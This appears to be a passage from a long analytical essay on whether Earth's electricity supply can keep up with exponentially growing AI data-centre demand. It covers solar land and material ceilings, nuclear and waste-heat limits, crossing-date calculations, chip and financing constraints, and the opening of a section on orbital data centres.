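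On-site gas plants protect other customers from higher bills but can worsen air pollution nearby. After xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis, reportedly without pollution controls, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Pollution controls and quieter equipment are affordable. Solar farms avoid the exhaust but may provoke disputes over the large amount of land they need.

Compensation is less likely to persuade residents who simply don't want a large industrial site nearby, and it can't secure a permit that the law forbids officials to grant. A moratorium, for example, suspends approvals for every developer in an area, whatever they offer. Lawsuits now challenge such moratoria as unconstitutional. A local ban may only move a project to the next county, but a statewide ban would push it onto a different grid, where the developer would have to apply for a connection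 again and might lose years.

Companies have so far found enough places to build. AIAIAI.FYI's map, updated in November 2026, shows 96 of the largest AI data centres in operation or under construction worldwide, and only eight projects contested, blocked or cancelled. The list of disputes is certainly incomplete, since opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects in one quarter of 2025. Developers can also move training to remote sites, because it doesn't need to be near users. Opposition has therefore redirected and delayed construction more than it has reduced the amount built nationally. That could change if more states impose moratoria, because developers would then compete for sites and grid capacity in the few places that still accept data centres.

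## How much electricity the Earth could supply

Queues, permits and delivery times affect how soon a data centre gets power, but they don't physically limit how much electricity the Earth could supply. The world generates an average of 3.6 TW of electricity today, and solar farms on about 4% of its land could produce more than ten times as much. But somewhere between 50 and 170 TW, suitable places for panels would start to run out, and heat from nuclear plants would begin to warm the climate noticeably.

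### Sunlight and land

Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. The Earth intercepts a disc of this light, but its surface has four times the disc's area, so the average over day and night and all latitudes is 340 watts per square metre (W/m²). Clouds and air reflect or absorb almost half, and about 185 W/m² reaches the ground. A panel that converts 20% of this produces 37 W/m². Rows of panels need gaps to avoid shading one another, and if panels cover 40% of the ground, the output is 15 watts per square metre of land. Dirt, heat and electrical losses reduce this to about 12 W/m².

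Real solar farms produce about as much. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, outlined 736 American solar farms on satellite images and compared each farm's area with its yearly output. As of 2019, the median farm with fixed panels produced 447 megawatt-hours per acre a year, or 12.6 W/m². Farms whose panels follow the sun produced 11.1 W/m², because they need wider gaps. The outlines exclude unused land around the panels, which can be substantial. At one Nevada project the panels and their equipment occupied only 69% of the leased site. Panels have improved since 2019, though, so 10 W/m² is a fair round number for a whole site:

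| Average power | Land needed | Share of all land | Compared with the unpopulated Sahara | Compared with farmland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 0.1 million km² | 0.07% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 10 TW | 1 million km² | 0.7% | 11% | 2% |
| 100 TW | 10 million km² | 7% | 111% | 20% |

At this density, solar farms covering an area slightly larger than Germany could generate as much electricity as the whole world does today. That area is about 4% of the Sahara (9 million km², according to Saxena, Brown and colleagues in *Advanced photovoltaic technology can reduce land requirements*) and less than 1% of the world's farmland (50 million km²).

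Some published power densities are much lower. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) uses 5.4 W/m², which would double every area in the table. That figure comes from a 2018 study that Bolinger and Bolinger criticise for relying on land estimates from 2013, when the solar industry was young. Their own measurements are more convincing.

The land needed for solar power varies widely between countries, mostly because they use very different amounts of electricity. *Global Photovoltaic Power Potential by Country* (Suri, Betak and colleagues, 2020) found that France would need about 1% of its territory to produce all its electricity from solar, Mexico 0.1% and Ethiopia 0.003%. Differences in sunshine matter less, since the same panel produces only a little over twice as much electricity in Namibia, the best country on average, as in Ireland, the worst.

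Using an entire desert could also change the weather elsewhere. Saxena and colleagues note that panels across the Sahara might bring more rain and vegetation to the region but cause drought in the Amazon and a loss of sea ice. The 100 TW row therefore considers only area and is not a building plan.

### Published estimates of the potential

Researchers usually estimate technical potential, which is the electricity that current technology could produce on suitable land, whatever the cost. *The Global Technical, Economic, and Feasible Potential of Renewable Electricity* (de La Beaumelle, Blok and colleagues, 2023) reviews these estimates. For large solar farms, they range from 101,000 to 13.6 million TWh a year (12 to 1,550 TW), with a median of 465,000 TWh (53 TW).

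Most of this range comes from judgements about which land is suitable. The studies generally exclude cities, nature reserves, water and most forests, but they differ on how much of the remaining land developers could use. They also use different row spacings and panel angles. The highest estimate, 1,550 TW, can't be right for present technology, because at 10 W/m² it would take 155 million km², which is more land than the Earth has. The median would take 5.3 million km², which is large but possible.

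One estimate for solar power in deserts is similarly optimistic. According to *What future for the Anthropocene?* (2015), a fifth of the Sahara could supply about 50 TW, and similar shares of the world's major deserts could supply 500 to 1,000 TW. The Sahara figure implies 25 W/m², at least twice what real solar farms achieve, because it doesn't allow for gaps between panels. Even at that density, supplying 500 to 1,000 TW would take 20 to 40 million km², two to four times the area of the whole Sahara.

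Other renewable sources add less. The median estimates are 22 TW for offshore wind, 1.8 TW for solar panels on roofs and 1.6 TW for hydropower. About a third of that hydropower is already in use. The estimates for wind are the most disputed. Turbines take energy out of the air and leave less for those downwind, so adding up what each turbine could produce alone overstates the total. *What future for the Anthropocene?* cites estimates for wind ranging from 1 to 80 TW.

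### Panels on water

The sea could provide more room for solar than the median estimate for land. *Global Atlas of Marine Floating Solar PV Potential* (Silalahi and Blakers, 2023) uses 40 years of hourly weather data to identify waters within 300 km of a coast that rarely have waves above 6 metres or winds above 15 metres per second. Floating panels there could generate about one million TWh a year, an average of 114 TW. The best areas are around Indonesia and in the Gulf of Guinea.

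This potential depends heavily on the size of waves the panels can survive. If they can withstand waves no higher than 4 metres, it falls to 225,000 TWh a year, or 26 TW, according to the Australian National University, where both researchers work. The calculation also assumes 200 watts of panels for every square metre of sea, which leaves no gaps for boats or maintenance. Engineers have little experience with solar panels at sea. One of the first systems, installed off the Chinese coast in 2022, had a capacity of half a megawatt.

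Lakes and reservoirs are calmer but much smaller. Panels on 30% of the surface of 114,555 reservoirs could produce 9,434 TWh a year, or an average of 1.1 TW, as Ziegler, Gibson and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Energy production and water savings from floating solar photovoltaics on global reservoirs*. Lancaster University's *Some countries could meet their total electricity needs from floating solar panels* gives only 0.15 TW for panels on 10% of nearly 68,000 lakes and reservoirs close to towns.

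### Materials for 10 TW

Supplying an average of 10 TW would take about 65 TW of solar panels. Saxena and colleagues calculate that a kilowatt of panels produces a global average of about 1,350 kilowatt-hours a year, which is a capacity factor of 15%. Abdelbaky, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Primary and Secondary Material Flows for the Future Global Deployment*, modelled the materials needed for up to 75 TW of panels by 2050, which would supply about 12 TW on average. They assumed that manufacturers would keep reducing the material in each panel.

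Copper is the tightest constraint in their results. The largest programme would use 280 million tonnes by 2050, about twelve years of present mine output. Its demand would peak in the mid-2040s at 15 million tonnes a year, or 65% of what the world's mines produce now, and other industries need copper too. But three-quarters of the programme's copper would go into cables, and aluminium can replace copper in many of them.

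The amount of silver needed for solar panels depends on how quickly manufacturers change their designs. In *Towards Multi-TW Scale Manufacturing of PV Technologies* (2021), Zhang, Kim and colleagues estimated that a standard panel contains 16.3 milligrams of silver per watt. At that rate, 65 TW of panels would take over a million tonnes, one and a half times the known reserves. Abdelbaky and colleagues project at most 200,000 tonnes, or 30% of reserves, which implies less than 3 milligrams per watt. They expect yearly use to peak at about 9,000 tonnes, hardly more than in 2024. The LBMA, the trade body for London's bullion market, projects about 17,000 tonnes in 2030 in its report *Facing Facts*. Bullion dealers gain from expectations of high demand, but the gap also shows how much future silver use depends on whether manufacturers replace silver with copper.

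Some advanced silicon cells also use indium. Building the largest programme with them would require three times the world's indium resources, according to the only available estimate, which dates from 2009. Manufacturers can make other silicon cells without indium.

Batteries to supply a constant 10 TW from solar power alone would use about half of the world's known lithium reserves. A site that runs only on solar needs about 16 hours of storage, so 10 TW would take 160 TWh of batteries. At roughly 0.1 kg of lithium per kilowatt-hour, they would contain 16 million tonnes. Known reserves are about 30 million tonnes, and mines produce around a quarter of a million tonnes a year. The 16 million tonnes is an upper estimate, because much of the demand falls in daylight and wind often blows at night. Sodium batteries, which need no lithium, are also on the market.

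Factories would have to expand too. If panels last 30 years, maintaining 65 TW of them would take 2.2 TW of replacements a year, over three times what developers installed in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the total would level off at about 19 TW, enough to generate an average of 3 TW. Battery installations would have to grow even more. At the 2025 rate of 250 GWh a year, installing 160 TWh of storage would take 640 years. If installations kept growing by 46% a year, as they did in 2025, it would take about 14 years.

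Materials therefore affect the speed and design of a 10 TW programme more than they limit its size. Goldschmidt, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Technological learning for resource efficient terawatt scale photovoltaics*, reached a similar conclusion for 80 to 170 TW of panels by 2100. They found that there would be serious shortages if the technology stopped improving, but not if it kept improving at its current rate. But with the materials per panel that Abdelbaky and colleagues expect, a 100 TW supply would take about a century of present copper output and more than twice the known silver reserves, so panels would have to use almost none of either metal.

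### Fission, geothermal and fusion

Uranium supply limits how much electricity today's types of reactor could produce. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts uranium resources at 10.7 million tonnes, about 180 years' supply at the present rate of use. Reactors of these types producing 10 TW of electricity would use it up in about six years. Breeder reactors, which turn the common form of uranium into fuel, could make the same uranium last several centuries at that output.

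Even with unlimited fuel, 10 TW would take about 11,000 large reactors, compared with a little over 400 now. If reactors last 60 years, building at the mid-1980s record of 30 GW a year would never bring capacity above 1.8 TW, because all new reactors would eventually be replacing old ones. Reactors turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so generating 10 TW would also produce 20 TW of waste heat. Removing it all by evaporation would take about 8,000 cubic metres of water a second, roughly half the flow of the Mississippi, so most of the plants would have to be on coasts and use seawater.

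The median estimate of geothermal potential in the review by de La Beaumelle and colleagues is 12,500 TWh a year, or 1.4 TW. The estimates vary mainly with the assumed drilling depth, and the highest, 182 TW, includes heat down to 10 km. But only about 47 TW of heat flows out of the Earth's interior, much of it through the seabed, and power plants convert only a fraction of the heat they use into electricity. Generating anything near the highest estimate would therefore use up heat stored in the rock faster than the interior replaces it. The rock would cool, and operators would have to keep drilling elsewhere.

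Fusion fuel would last far longer than fission fuel, but fusion is not yet a commercial source of electricity. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in seawater holds over twenty million times as much energy as all coal, oil, gas and uranium resources, enough to supply 100 TW of electricity for more than a billion years. They assume reactors that run on deuterium alone, which is much harder to fuse than the mixture of deuterium and tritium that most companies plan to use. Tritium barely occurs in nature, so plants that use the mixture would have to make tritium from lithium. If engineers solve these problems, heat will limit how much electricity fusion can supply.

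### Waste heat

Almost all electricity ends as heat, including the electricity used by chips. The Earth's surface area is 510 million km², so 1 W/m² across it equals 510 TW. Humanity's total energy use is about 20 TW, or 0.04 W/m². The greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 3.5 W/m², nearly ninety times as much. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) estimates that heat from energy use has warmed the planet by 0.012 °C.

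Heat from energy use would become dangerous if that use grew enough. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018), about 12,000 TW of heat would warm the Earth by 7 °C. That calculation holds the planet's reflectivity and its ability to radiate heat constant, but warming melts ice and adds water vapour to the air, and both cause more warming. At the usual estimate of about 0.8 °C of warming for each added watt per square metre, 7 °C would take closer to 5,000 TW.

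Nachtrieb and Smith set a far higher limit, where the surface reaches 100 °C. Their formula gives about 440,000 TW, partly because it starts from −18 °C, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space, instead of the average surface temperature of about 15 °C. Crops would fail and people would die long before that limit, whichever starting temperature is used. One W/m² of added heat is a more useful ceiling, since it would eventually add about 0.8 °C to the warming from greenhouse gases. Conventional nuclear plants produce three watts of heat for each watt of electricity, so they would reach this ceiling at 170 TW of electrical output. Fusion plants that use steam turbines would have a similar limit.

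Researchers disagree about whether solar power counts towards this ceiling. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) argues that using energy from any source heats the Earth directly. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* treats heat from renewables as already part of the Earth's energy balance, and *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) accepts that wind, hydroelectric and tidal power may add no heat directly. Solar panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected, so their effect depends on what they cover.

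Suppose 100 watts of sunlight fall on a panel that reflects 10, turns 20 into electricity and warms up with the other 70. The electricity becomes heat too, so the total is 90 watts. Bright desert sand might have absorbed 65 watts of the same sunlight, which leaves 25 watts of new heat for 20 watts of electricity. Grassland would have absorbed about 80, and the sea about 94:

| Source of electricity | New heat per watt of electricity |
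|---|---|
| Conventional nuclear plant | about 3 W |
| Efficient gas plant | about 1.7 W, plus greenhouse warming |
| Solar panels on bright desert | about 1.3 W |
| Solar panels on grassland | about 0.5 W |
| Solar panels on the sea | about none |

With these illustrative reflectivities, both sides are partly right. Solar power in a desert adds heat, but less than half as much as nuclear power. At 100 TW, solar would add about 0.25 W/m² averaged over the planet, so it would run short of land before its heat became the main problem.

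Heat can matter locally much sooner. A 1 GW data centre on one square kilometre releases 1,000 W/m², as much as the midday sun, but wind quickly dilutes the heat. If a breeze of 5 metres per second mixes it through a layer of air 500 metres deep and 10 km wide, the breeze carries away about 30 GW for each degree the air warms, so a 5 GW cluster would warm the air downwind by less than 0.2 °C. On a still night, when the air mixes less, the effect could be ten times larger. Local heating is a reason to spread data centres out, but it does not limit how many the world can have.

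### The ceilings compared

The doublings below start from the 3.6 TW the world generates today for all purposes. The most plausible large ceilings, from 53 TW for solar on land to 170 TW for nuclear power, are less than two doublings apart. Even combining nuclear power with solar on calm seas and the median estimate for solar on land would add only one doubling to nuclear power alone.

| Ceiling | Average power | Doublings above present generation |
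|---|---|---|
| Geothermal, median estimate | 1.4 TW | none |
| Solar on 1% of the world's land | 15 TW | 2.0 |
| Offshore wind, median estimate | 22 TW | 2.6 |
| Floating solar, waves up to 4 metres | 26 TW | 2.8 |
| Solar on land, median estimate | 53 TW | 3.9 |
| Solar across the unpopulated Sahara | 90 TW | 4.6 |
| Floating solar, waves up to 6 metres | 114 TW | 5.0 |
| Nuclear fission or fusion, at 1 W/m² of waste heat | 170 TW | 5.5 |
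| Solar farms on all land, including Antarctica | 1,490 TW | 8.7 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 173,500 TW | 15.5 |

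## When exponential demand would pass supply on Earth

At the end of 2025, AI's power capacity was about 30 GW, less than 1% of the 3,630 GW that the world's power plants generated on average that year. If AI's capacity keeps doubling every ten to fourteen months, it will pass total world generation between 2032 and 2034, and the physical ceilings a few years later. Shortages of chips and money will probably slow this growth well before then.

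### The crossing time

Suppose AI's demand for power starts at D₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, while world supply starts at S₀ and grows at a continuous rate s. Demand catches up with supply after t years, when the two are equal:

D₀ × e^(gt) = S₀ × e^(st)

Taking the logarithm of both sides and solving for t gives the crossing time:

t = ln(S₀ ÷ D₀) ÷ (g − s)

The top of the fraction measures how far supply is ahead at the start, and the bottom measures how fast demand closes the gap. If g is no larger than s, demand never catches up.

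Demand starts at Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW (D₀), and supply starts at 3,630 GW (S₀), calculated from the world total in Argus Media. Supply is therefore 121 times demand, and the natural logarithm of 121 is 4.80. The IEA forecasts growth of 3.6% a year, which gives supply a continuous growth rate (s) of 0.035. If demand doubles every fourteen months, its growth rate (g) is 0.693 ÷ (14/12), or 0.594. Demand would then pass supply after 4.80 ÷ (0.594 − 0.035), or 8.6 years.

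| Growth of AI's power capacity | g | Years from end of 2025 | AI passes world generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months | 0.832 | 6.0 | start of 2032 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 0.693 | 7.3 | spring 2033 |
| Doubles every 14 months | 0.594 | 8.6 | mid-2034 |
| Grows 50% a year | 0.405 | 13.0 | end of 2038 |
| Triples in five years | 0.220 | 26.0 | start of 2052 |

The ten-month doubling time is for the largest single sites, which have grown faster than the industry, so 2032 is early even if the trend continues unbroken. A doubling time of twelve to fourteen months fits recent chip sales better. The 50% is the growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres in 2025, and the last row extends the IEA's central projection for those sites for decades beyond 2030. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites an extrapolation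 by the research institute RAND in which AI data centres need 68 GW by 2027 and up to 327 GW by 2030. At that rate, demand would double about every sixteen months and pass supply around 2035.

All the dates in the table are somewhat too early, because the table compares AI's power capacity with the average output of power plants. AI drew an average of only 11 to 19 GW at the end of 2025. Starting from that range, demand would pass supply in 2032 or 2033 if it doubled every ten months, in 2035 or 2036 if it doubled every fourteen months, and between 2054 and 2057 at the IEA's growth rate.

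The doubling time matters far more than the starting point. For doubling times between ten and fourteen months, each extra month delays the date when demand passes supply by about eight months. Lowering the starting point from 30 GW to 24 GW, by assuming a site overhead of 2 instead of 2.5, would delay that date by only three to five months at these doubling times.

In the fast-growth cases for AI, doubling the world's electricity generation overnight would delay the dates when demand passes supply by only ten to fifteen months, and faster growth in supply would not delay them any longer. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts growth of 3.8% for 2027, which would move these dates by less than two weeks if it continued. Even growth of 10% a year would delay them by only six months to a year. But on the IEA's path for AI, the same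 10% would delay the crossing by more than twelve years. Building power plants faster would therefore delay the crossing most if AI's growth slows down.

### When AI would take all the new electricity

AI would strain the electricity supply well before it needed as much electricity as the whole world generates. The IEA forecasts that world consumption will grow by 126 GW a year to 2030. If AI alone added more than that in a year, either power companies would have to build more than the IEA forecasts or other users would have to cut back.

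| Year | Added by AI, doubling every 10 months | Added by AI, doubling every 14 months | Added by AI, tripling in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 39 GW | 24 GW | 7 GW |
| 2027 | 89 GW | 44 GW | 9 GW |
| 2028 | 205 GW | 80 GW | 11 GW |
| 2029 | 472 GW | 145 GW | 14 GW |
| 2030 | 1,084 GW | 262 GW | 18 GW |

AI's additions pass 126 GW in 2028 if its capacity doubles every ten months and in 2029 if it doubles every fourteen. On the IEA's path, they would not overtake the growth in supply until the early 2040s. Using AI's average power draw instead of its capacity delays the first two dates by up to two years, to 2028 or 2029 for ten-month doubling and 2030 or 2031 for fourteen-month doubling.

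The 126 GW figure is a forecast of what customers will use, so demand could pass it without the world running out of electricity. In 2025, China alone completed power plants that can produce almost that much. But a developer who wants power in 2029 has to order many kinds of plant by 2026 or 2027, and few power companies will build for a trend they expect to end.

### How soon demand would reach the physical ceilings

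A physical ceiling C does not grow, so s is zero and the formula becomes t = ln(C ÷ D₀) ÷ g. The table uses three ceilings: the median estimate for solar farms on land (53 TW), the output at which waste heat from nuclear plants would noticeably warm the climate (170 TW), and all the sunlight that reaches the Earth (173,500 TW).

| AI's power capacity | Passes world generation | Passes 53 TW | Passes 170 TW | Passes all sunlight |
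|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months | 2032 | end of 2034 | 2036 | 2044 |
| Doubles every 14 months | 2034 | 2038 | 2040 | 2052 |
| Triples in five years | 2052 | 2060 | 2065 | 2096 |

On the fast trends, AI's electricity use would take three or four years to grow from as much as the world now produces to the most that solar farms on land could plausibly supply. Builders could not expand the supply almost fifteenfold in that time, so the speed of construction would limit AI before the solar resource on land did.

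The last column shows that growth at this pace must end within a few decades, whatever anyone builds on the ground. Anyone who argues that Earth will run out of power in the 2030s assumes that nothing else will stop this growth first. The supply of chips, the supply of capital, or what customers will pay could each do so.

### Chips and the factories that make them

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computing used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delays that build up when a very large model has to perform its calculations in sequence. Electricity would probably limit training first, followed by chips. A training run spread over many American sites might obtain 2 to 45 GW, and manufacturers could probably provide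 100 million H100-equivalents for training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The study concluded that training runs 5,000 times the size of a leading 2024 model would probably be feasible by 2030.

Its forecast for electricity now looks cautious. It projected that AI data centres in the United States would have roughly 30 GW available by 2030, but the AI chips sold worldwide already needed that much by the end of 2025. So far, chip supply has been a tighter constraint than electricity. In March 2026, Epoch AI found that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, had limited AI chip production in 2025, while factories could make enough processors.

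A fourteen-month doubling requires 44 GW of new capacity in 2027. The memory shortage that the IEA describes limits the world to 30 to 35 GW of new data centres that year, so the trend should slow unless memory makers produce more than analysts expect.

New chip factories cost little compared with what AI companies already spend. In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), Romeo Dean and Dwarkesh Patel, an AI forecaster and a podcaster, calculate that Nvidia's 2025 earnings could pay for the last three years of investment by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips. TSMC had invested $150 billion in five years, and about $6 billion of that, spread over the life of the factories, was enough to produce the chips Nvidia sold for $200 billion in one year. If chip factories limit AI's growth, it will be because they take time to build and their owners are unsure of future demand.

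Those doubts are reasonable, because a factory for turbines, transformers or copper wire has to run for ten to thirty years to repay its cost at normal profit margins. Dean and Patel recall that turbine makers expanded heavily in the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to surge, and nearly went bankrupt when it did not. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's account of the IEA's findings, reports that manufacturers are cautious again and plan to expand existing factories modestly and build few new ones. AI companies could overcome this caution by paying much more. Turbine makers expect to sell about 100 GW of turbines for $100 billion over five years, and doubling that price would give them another $100 billion, or about twenty years of investment at the present rate.

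Even with more money, the supply of skilled workers would grow more slowly. The 1.2 GW Stargate site in Abilene employs more than 5,000 people in construction. At that ratio, building 145 GW at once would take about 600,000 workers. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in all, so this might be possible with high wages and prefabricated buildings. But in the year before the mid-2034 crossing, builders would have to add about 2,200 GW, which would take over 9 million workers.

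### The money needed to keep doubling

Amazon's New Carlisle site cost $35 billion for about 1.1 GW, according to Epoch AI, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Dean and Patel expect $2 trillion to buy about 66 GW in 2030, or $30 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, puts the cost at up to $50 billion per gigawatt, according to The Information. Better chips are unlikely to reduce the cost per gigawatt much, because the power demand added per dollar spent on Nvidia's chips has stayed about the same from one generation to the next.

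At $30 billion to $35 billion per gigawatt, a fourteen-month doubling soon requires far more than investors expect the hyperscalers to spend. The forecasts are the analysts' consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*:

| Year | Capacity added | Cost | Hyperscalers' expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 24 GW | $0.7–0.9 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| 2027 | 44 GW | $1.3–1.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
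| 2028 | 80 GW | $2.4–2.8 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | 145 GW | $4.3–5.1 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | 262 GW | $7.9–9.2 trillion | $1.2 trillion |

Hyperscalers' spending in 2026 is about what the trend requires, although some of it goes to things other than AI data centres, and other companies build some of the capacity. By 2029, keeping up with the trend would cost about four times what analysts expect hyperscalers to spend. If spending levelled off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year, it would buy 31 to 40 GW a year, and AI's capacity would grow by a roughly constant amount instead of doubling. That amount is less than a third of the yearly growth in world electricity supply, so AI's demand would never reach the total supply.

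Analysts have repeatedly underestimated this spending, however. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). They also began 2024 and 2025 expecting growth of about 20%, and it exceeded 50% both times, according to Quartz. Their forecast of flat spending from 2027 may simply reflect their reluctance to predict another surge.

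Still, the hyperscalers can no longer pay for such growth out of their own income. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 70% a year from mid-2023 to early 2026, while the cash generated by their businesses grew by 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, though Oracle has already passed that point and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. All five remain profitable because they spread the cost of a data centre over its life in their accounts. But they would have to fund further growth at this pace with savings, loans or new shares, and FactSet (2026) reports that they are turning to debt, share sales and leases.

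Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, obtained computing capacity that it could not afford to buy. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a new company that buys over 1 GW of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Five data-centre projects for Anthropic raised another $15.2 billion, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. When Anthropic announced the programme, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year.

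Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers. The Anthropic loans support that conclusion for the next year or two, but the same arrangement would be hard to repeat at the scale the trend requires. The lenders and Broadcom hope to finance more than 20 GW through 2028, while doubling every fourteen months would require 80 GW in 2028 alone. Broadcom's guarantee on the first deal could require it to pay up to $29 billion. Guarantees in the same proportion for 145 GW a year would total about $4 trillion, more than any group of suppliers could credibly promise.

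Unless the world economy grows enormously, companies will run out of money to build AI data centres before they run out of electricity on Earth. On the fast trends, they would have to add 2,200 to 2,500 GW of data centres in the year before demand passed supply, at a cost of $66 trillion or more. That is over half of what the world economy now produces in a year. Putting the data centres in orbit would not change this, because most of the money goes on chips.

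### What customers would have to pay

Investors will keep lending only if they expect AI to earn the money back. Dean and Patel put chips at 60% to 70% of a data centre's cost. If chips last three to five years and everything else lasts fifteen, a gigawatt costs about $5 billion to $8 billion a year to own, before interest, electricity and staff. If demand doubles every fourteen months, it would reach 585 GW at the end of 2030, and AI would need to earn at least $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. When demand passes supply in 2034, AI would need to earn roughly $25 trillion to $40 trillion a year.

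Anthropic's revenue had reached a yearly rate of $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Their combined revenue would have to grow about 2.3- to 2.5-fold a year to rise from $72 billion to $3 trillion or more by the end of 2030. Both companies had recently been growing at least that fast, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. The comparison is rough because the two companies used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Many of the other chips are used for work such as choosing advertisements and videos, and nobody counts the earnings from that work as AI revenue.

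There were grounds for doubt when revenue was lower. *AI Capex Arms Race* cites an estimate by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needed $600 billion a year to justify its spending and was earning $50 billion to $100 billion. Quartz cites an MIT report in which 95% of companies' AI trials produced no measurable financial return. The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen by a median of fifty-fold a year, so revenue can grow only if customers keep moving to more demanding uses. So far they have. The IEA found that the revenue of major model providers rose fivefold in a year while their active users rose threefold, so average revenue per user increased.

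Revenue of $3 trillion a year would therefore be extraordinary but not absurd. Dean and Patel calculate that if all 27 million of the world's software engineers had AI agents costing $1,000 a month, the total would be $324 billion a year. Reaching $3 trillion would take about nine markets of that size. White-collar wages worldwide come to tens of trillions of dollars a year, so AI companies could earn the $25 trillion to $40 trillion needed in 2034 only if AI did a large share of all office work and they charged nearly full wages for it.

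### If AI speeds up the economy

AI that could do most work might also remove the limits on its own growth. It could design chips and power plants, run factories, and use robots to build them. The extra output would pay for more chips, which would do more work. Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, quadrupling their computing each year would require total spending on AI to more than double every year. Spending would rise from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to $16 trillion by 2031. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

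Published estimates of such an effect vary widely. The IEA, using economic modelling with the OECD, found that growth driven by AI could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1% to 4%. It added up productivity gains task by task and found most of them in office work in rich countries, where extra income adds little to energy use. It also estimated that known uses of AI could save about 3% of the world's energy by 2035, which might cancel the increase. In Dean and Patel's scenario of explosive growth, by contrast, AI automates so much work that the world economy is growing by 30% a year in 2035.

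The estimates differ mainly because the IEA treats AI as a tool that makes existing workers more productive, while Dean and Patel suppose that it replaces workers and multiplies like machinery. AI's abilities in software and mathematics in 2026 make the IEA's range look low for office work. Those abilities are much weaker evidence that AI can soon build power plants, because that depends on robots, permits and the time concrete takes to set. The clearest economic effect so far is investment in computing infrastructure, which, according to Epoch AI, rose from 0.7% to 1.4% of American output by early 2026.

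In Dean and Patel's explosive-growth scenario, the world economy grows by 30% a year, but AI's power demand still falls behind its present trend. AI draws about 1,030 GW in 2036, twice as much power as the United States now generates. If demand kept doubling every fourteen months, it would reach that level at the end of 2031, more than four years earlier. Dean and Patel chose these numbers for illustration and do not offer the scenario as a forecast. In their other scenario, investment collapses around 2029 and then grows by 5% a year, hardly faster than the electricity supply. AI's demand would then take centuries to catch up with supply, if it ever did.

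Faster economic growth would also expand the electricity supply. Suppose world generation grew by 30% a year from the end of 2025 while AI's capacity doubled every fourteen months. AI's demand would then pass world generation in 2040 instead of 2034, but by then AI would need about 160 TW, three times the median estimate of what solar farms on land could supply. World generation would pass that estimate in early 2036. Economic growth fast enough to pay for the trend would therefore exhaust the Earth's most practical source of electricity within about ten years, and this is the case in which AI would physically need power from space.

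## How a data centre in orbit would be powered, cooled and connected

Companies are already designing data centres for orbit, years before Earth could run short of power. In June 2026, SpaceX showed the design of AI1, its first satellite for AI. Its solar panels produce 250 watts per square metre and 150 kW in total, according to Quartz (2026), so they cover about 600 square metres. About 820 kW of sunlight falls on that area. The panels turn 18% of it into electricity, and the rest warms them or bounces off. The chips turn almost all of the electricity into heat, which a separate radiator has to send into space.

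### An orbit in near-constant sunlight

Most satellites in low orbit spend a good part of their time in the Earth's shadow. A satellite at 550 km circles the Earth every 95 minutes and, in an ordinary orbit, can be in shadow for up to 36 of them, according to *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit skirts the shadow because it passes close to the poles and stays above the line between day and night.

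The Earth's bulge at the equator keeps the orbit facing the Sun. Without it, the plane of the orbit would stay fixed in space while the Earth travels round the Sun, and after three months the satellite would be passing over places where it was noon or midnight. The pull of the bulge slowly turns the plane, and at the right tilt, about 98° from the equator at an altitude of 600 km, it turns exactly once a year.

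Sources disagree about how constant the sunlight is. Turyshev lists almost no shadow for a dawn-dusk orbit at 600 km. Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*, chose 1,600 km because lower orbits would not avoid the shadow all year. Bargatin and colleagues are right, because the tilt of the Earth's axis makes a low dawn-dusk orbit pass through the shadow around one of the solstices. Turyshev's own eclipse formula gives up to about 20 minutes of darkness per orbit at 600 km, in a season that lasts about three months. Over the whole year, a satellite at that height is in sunlight about 96% of the time, close to the 95% that Forethought assumes.

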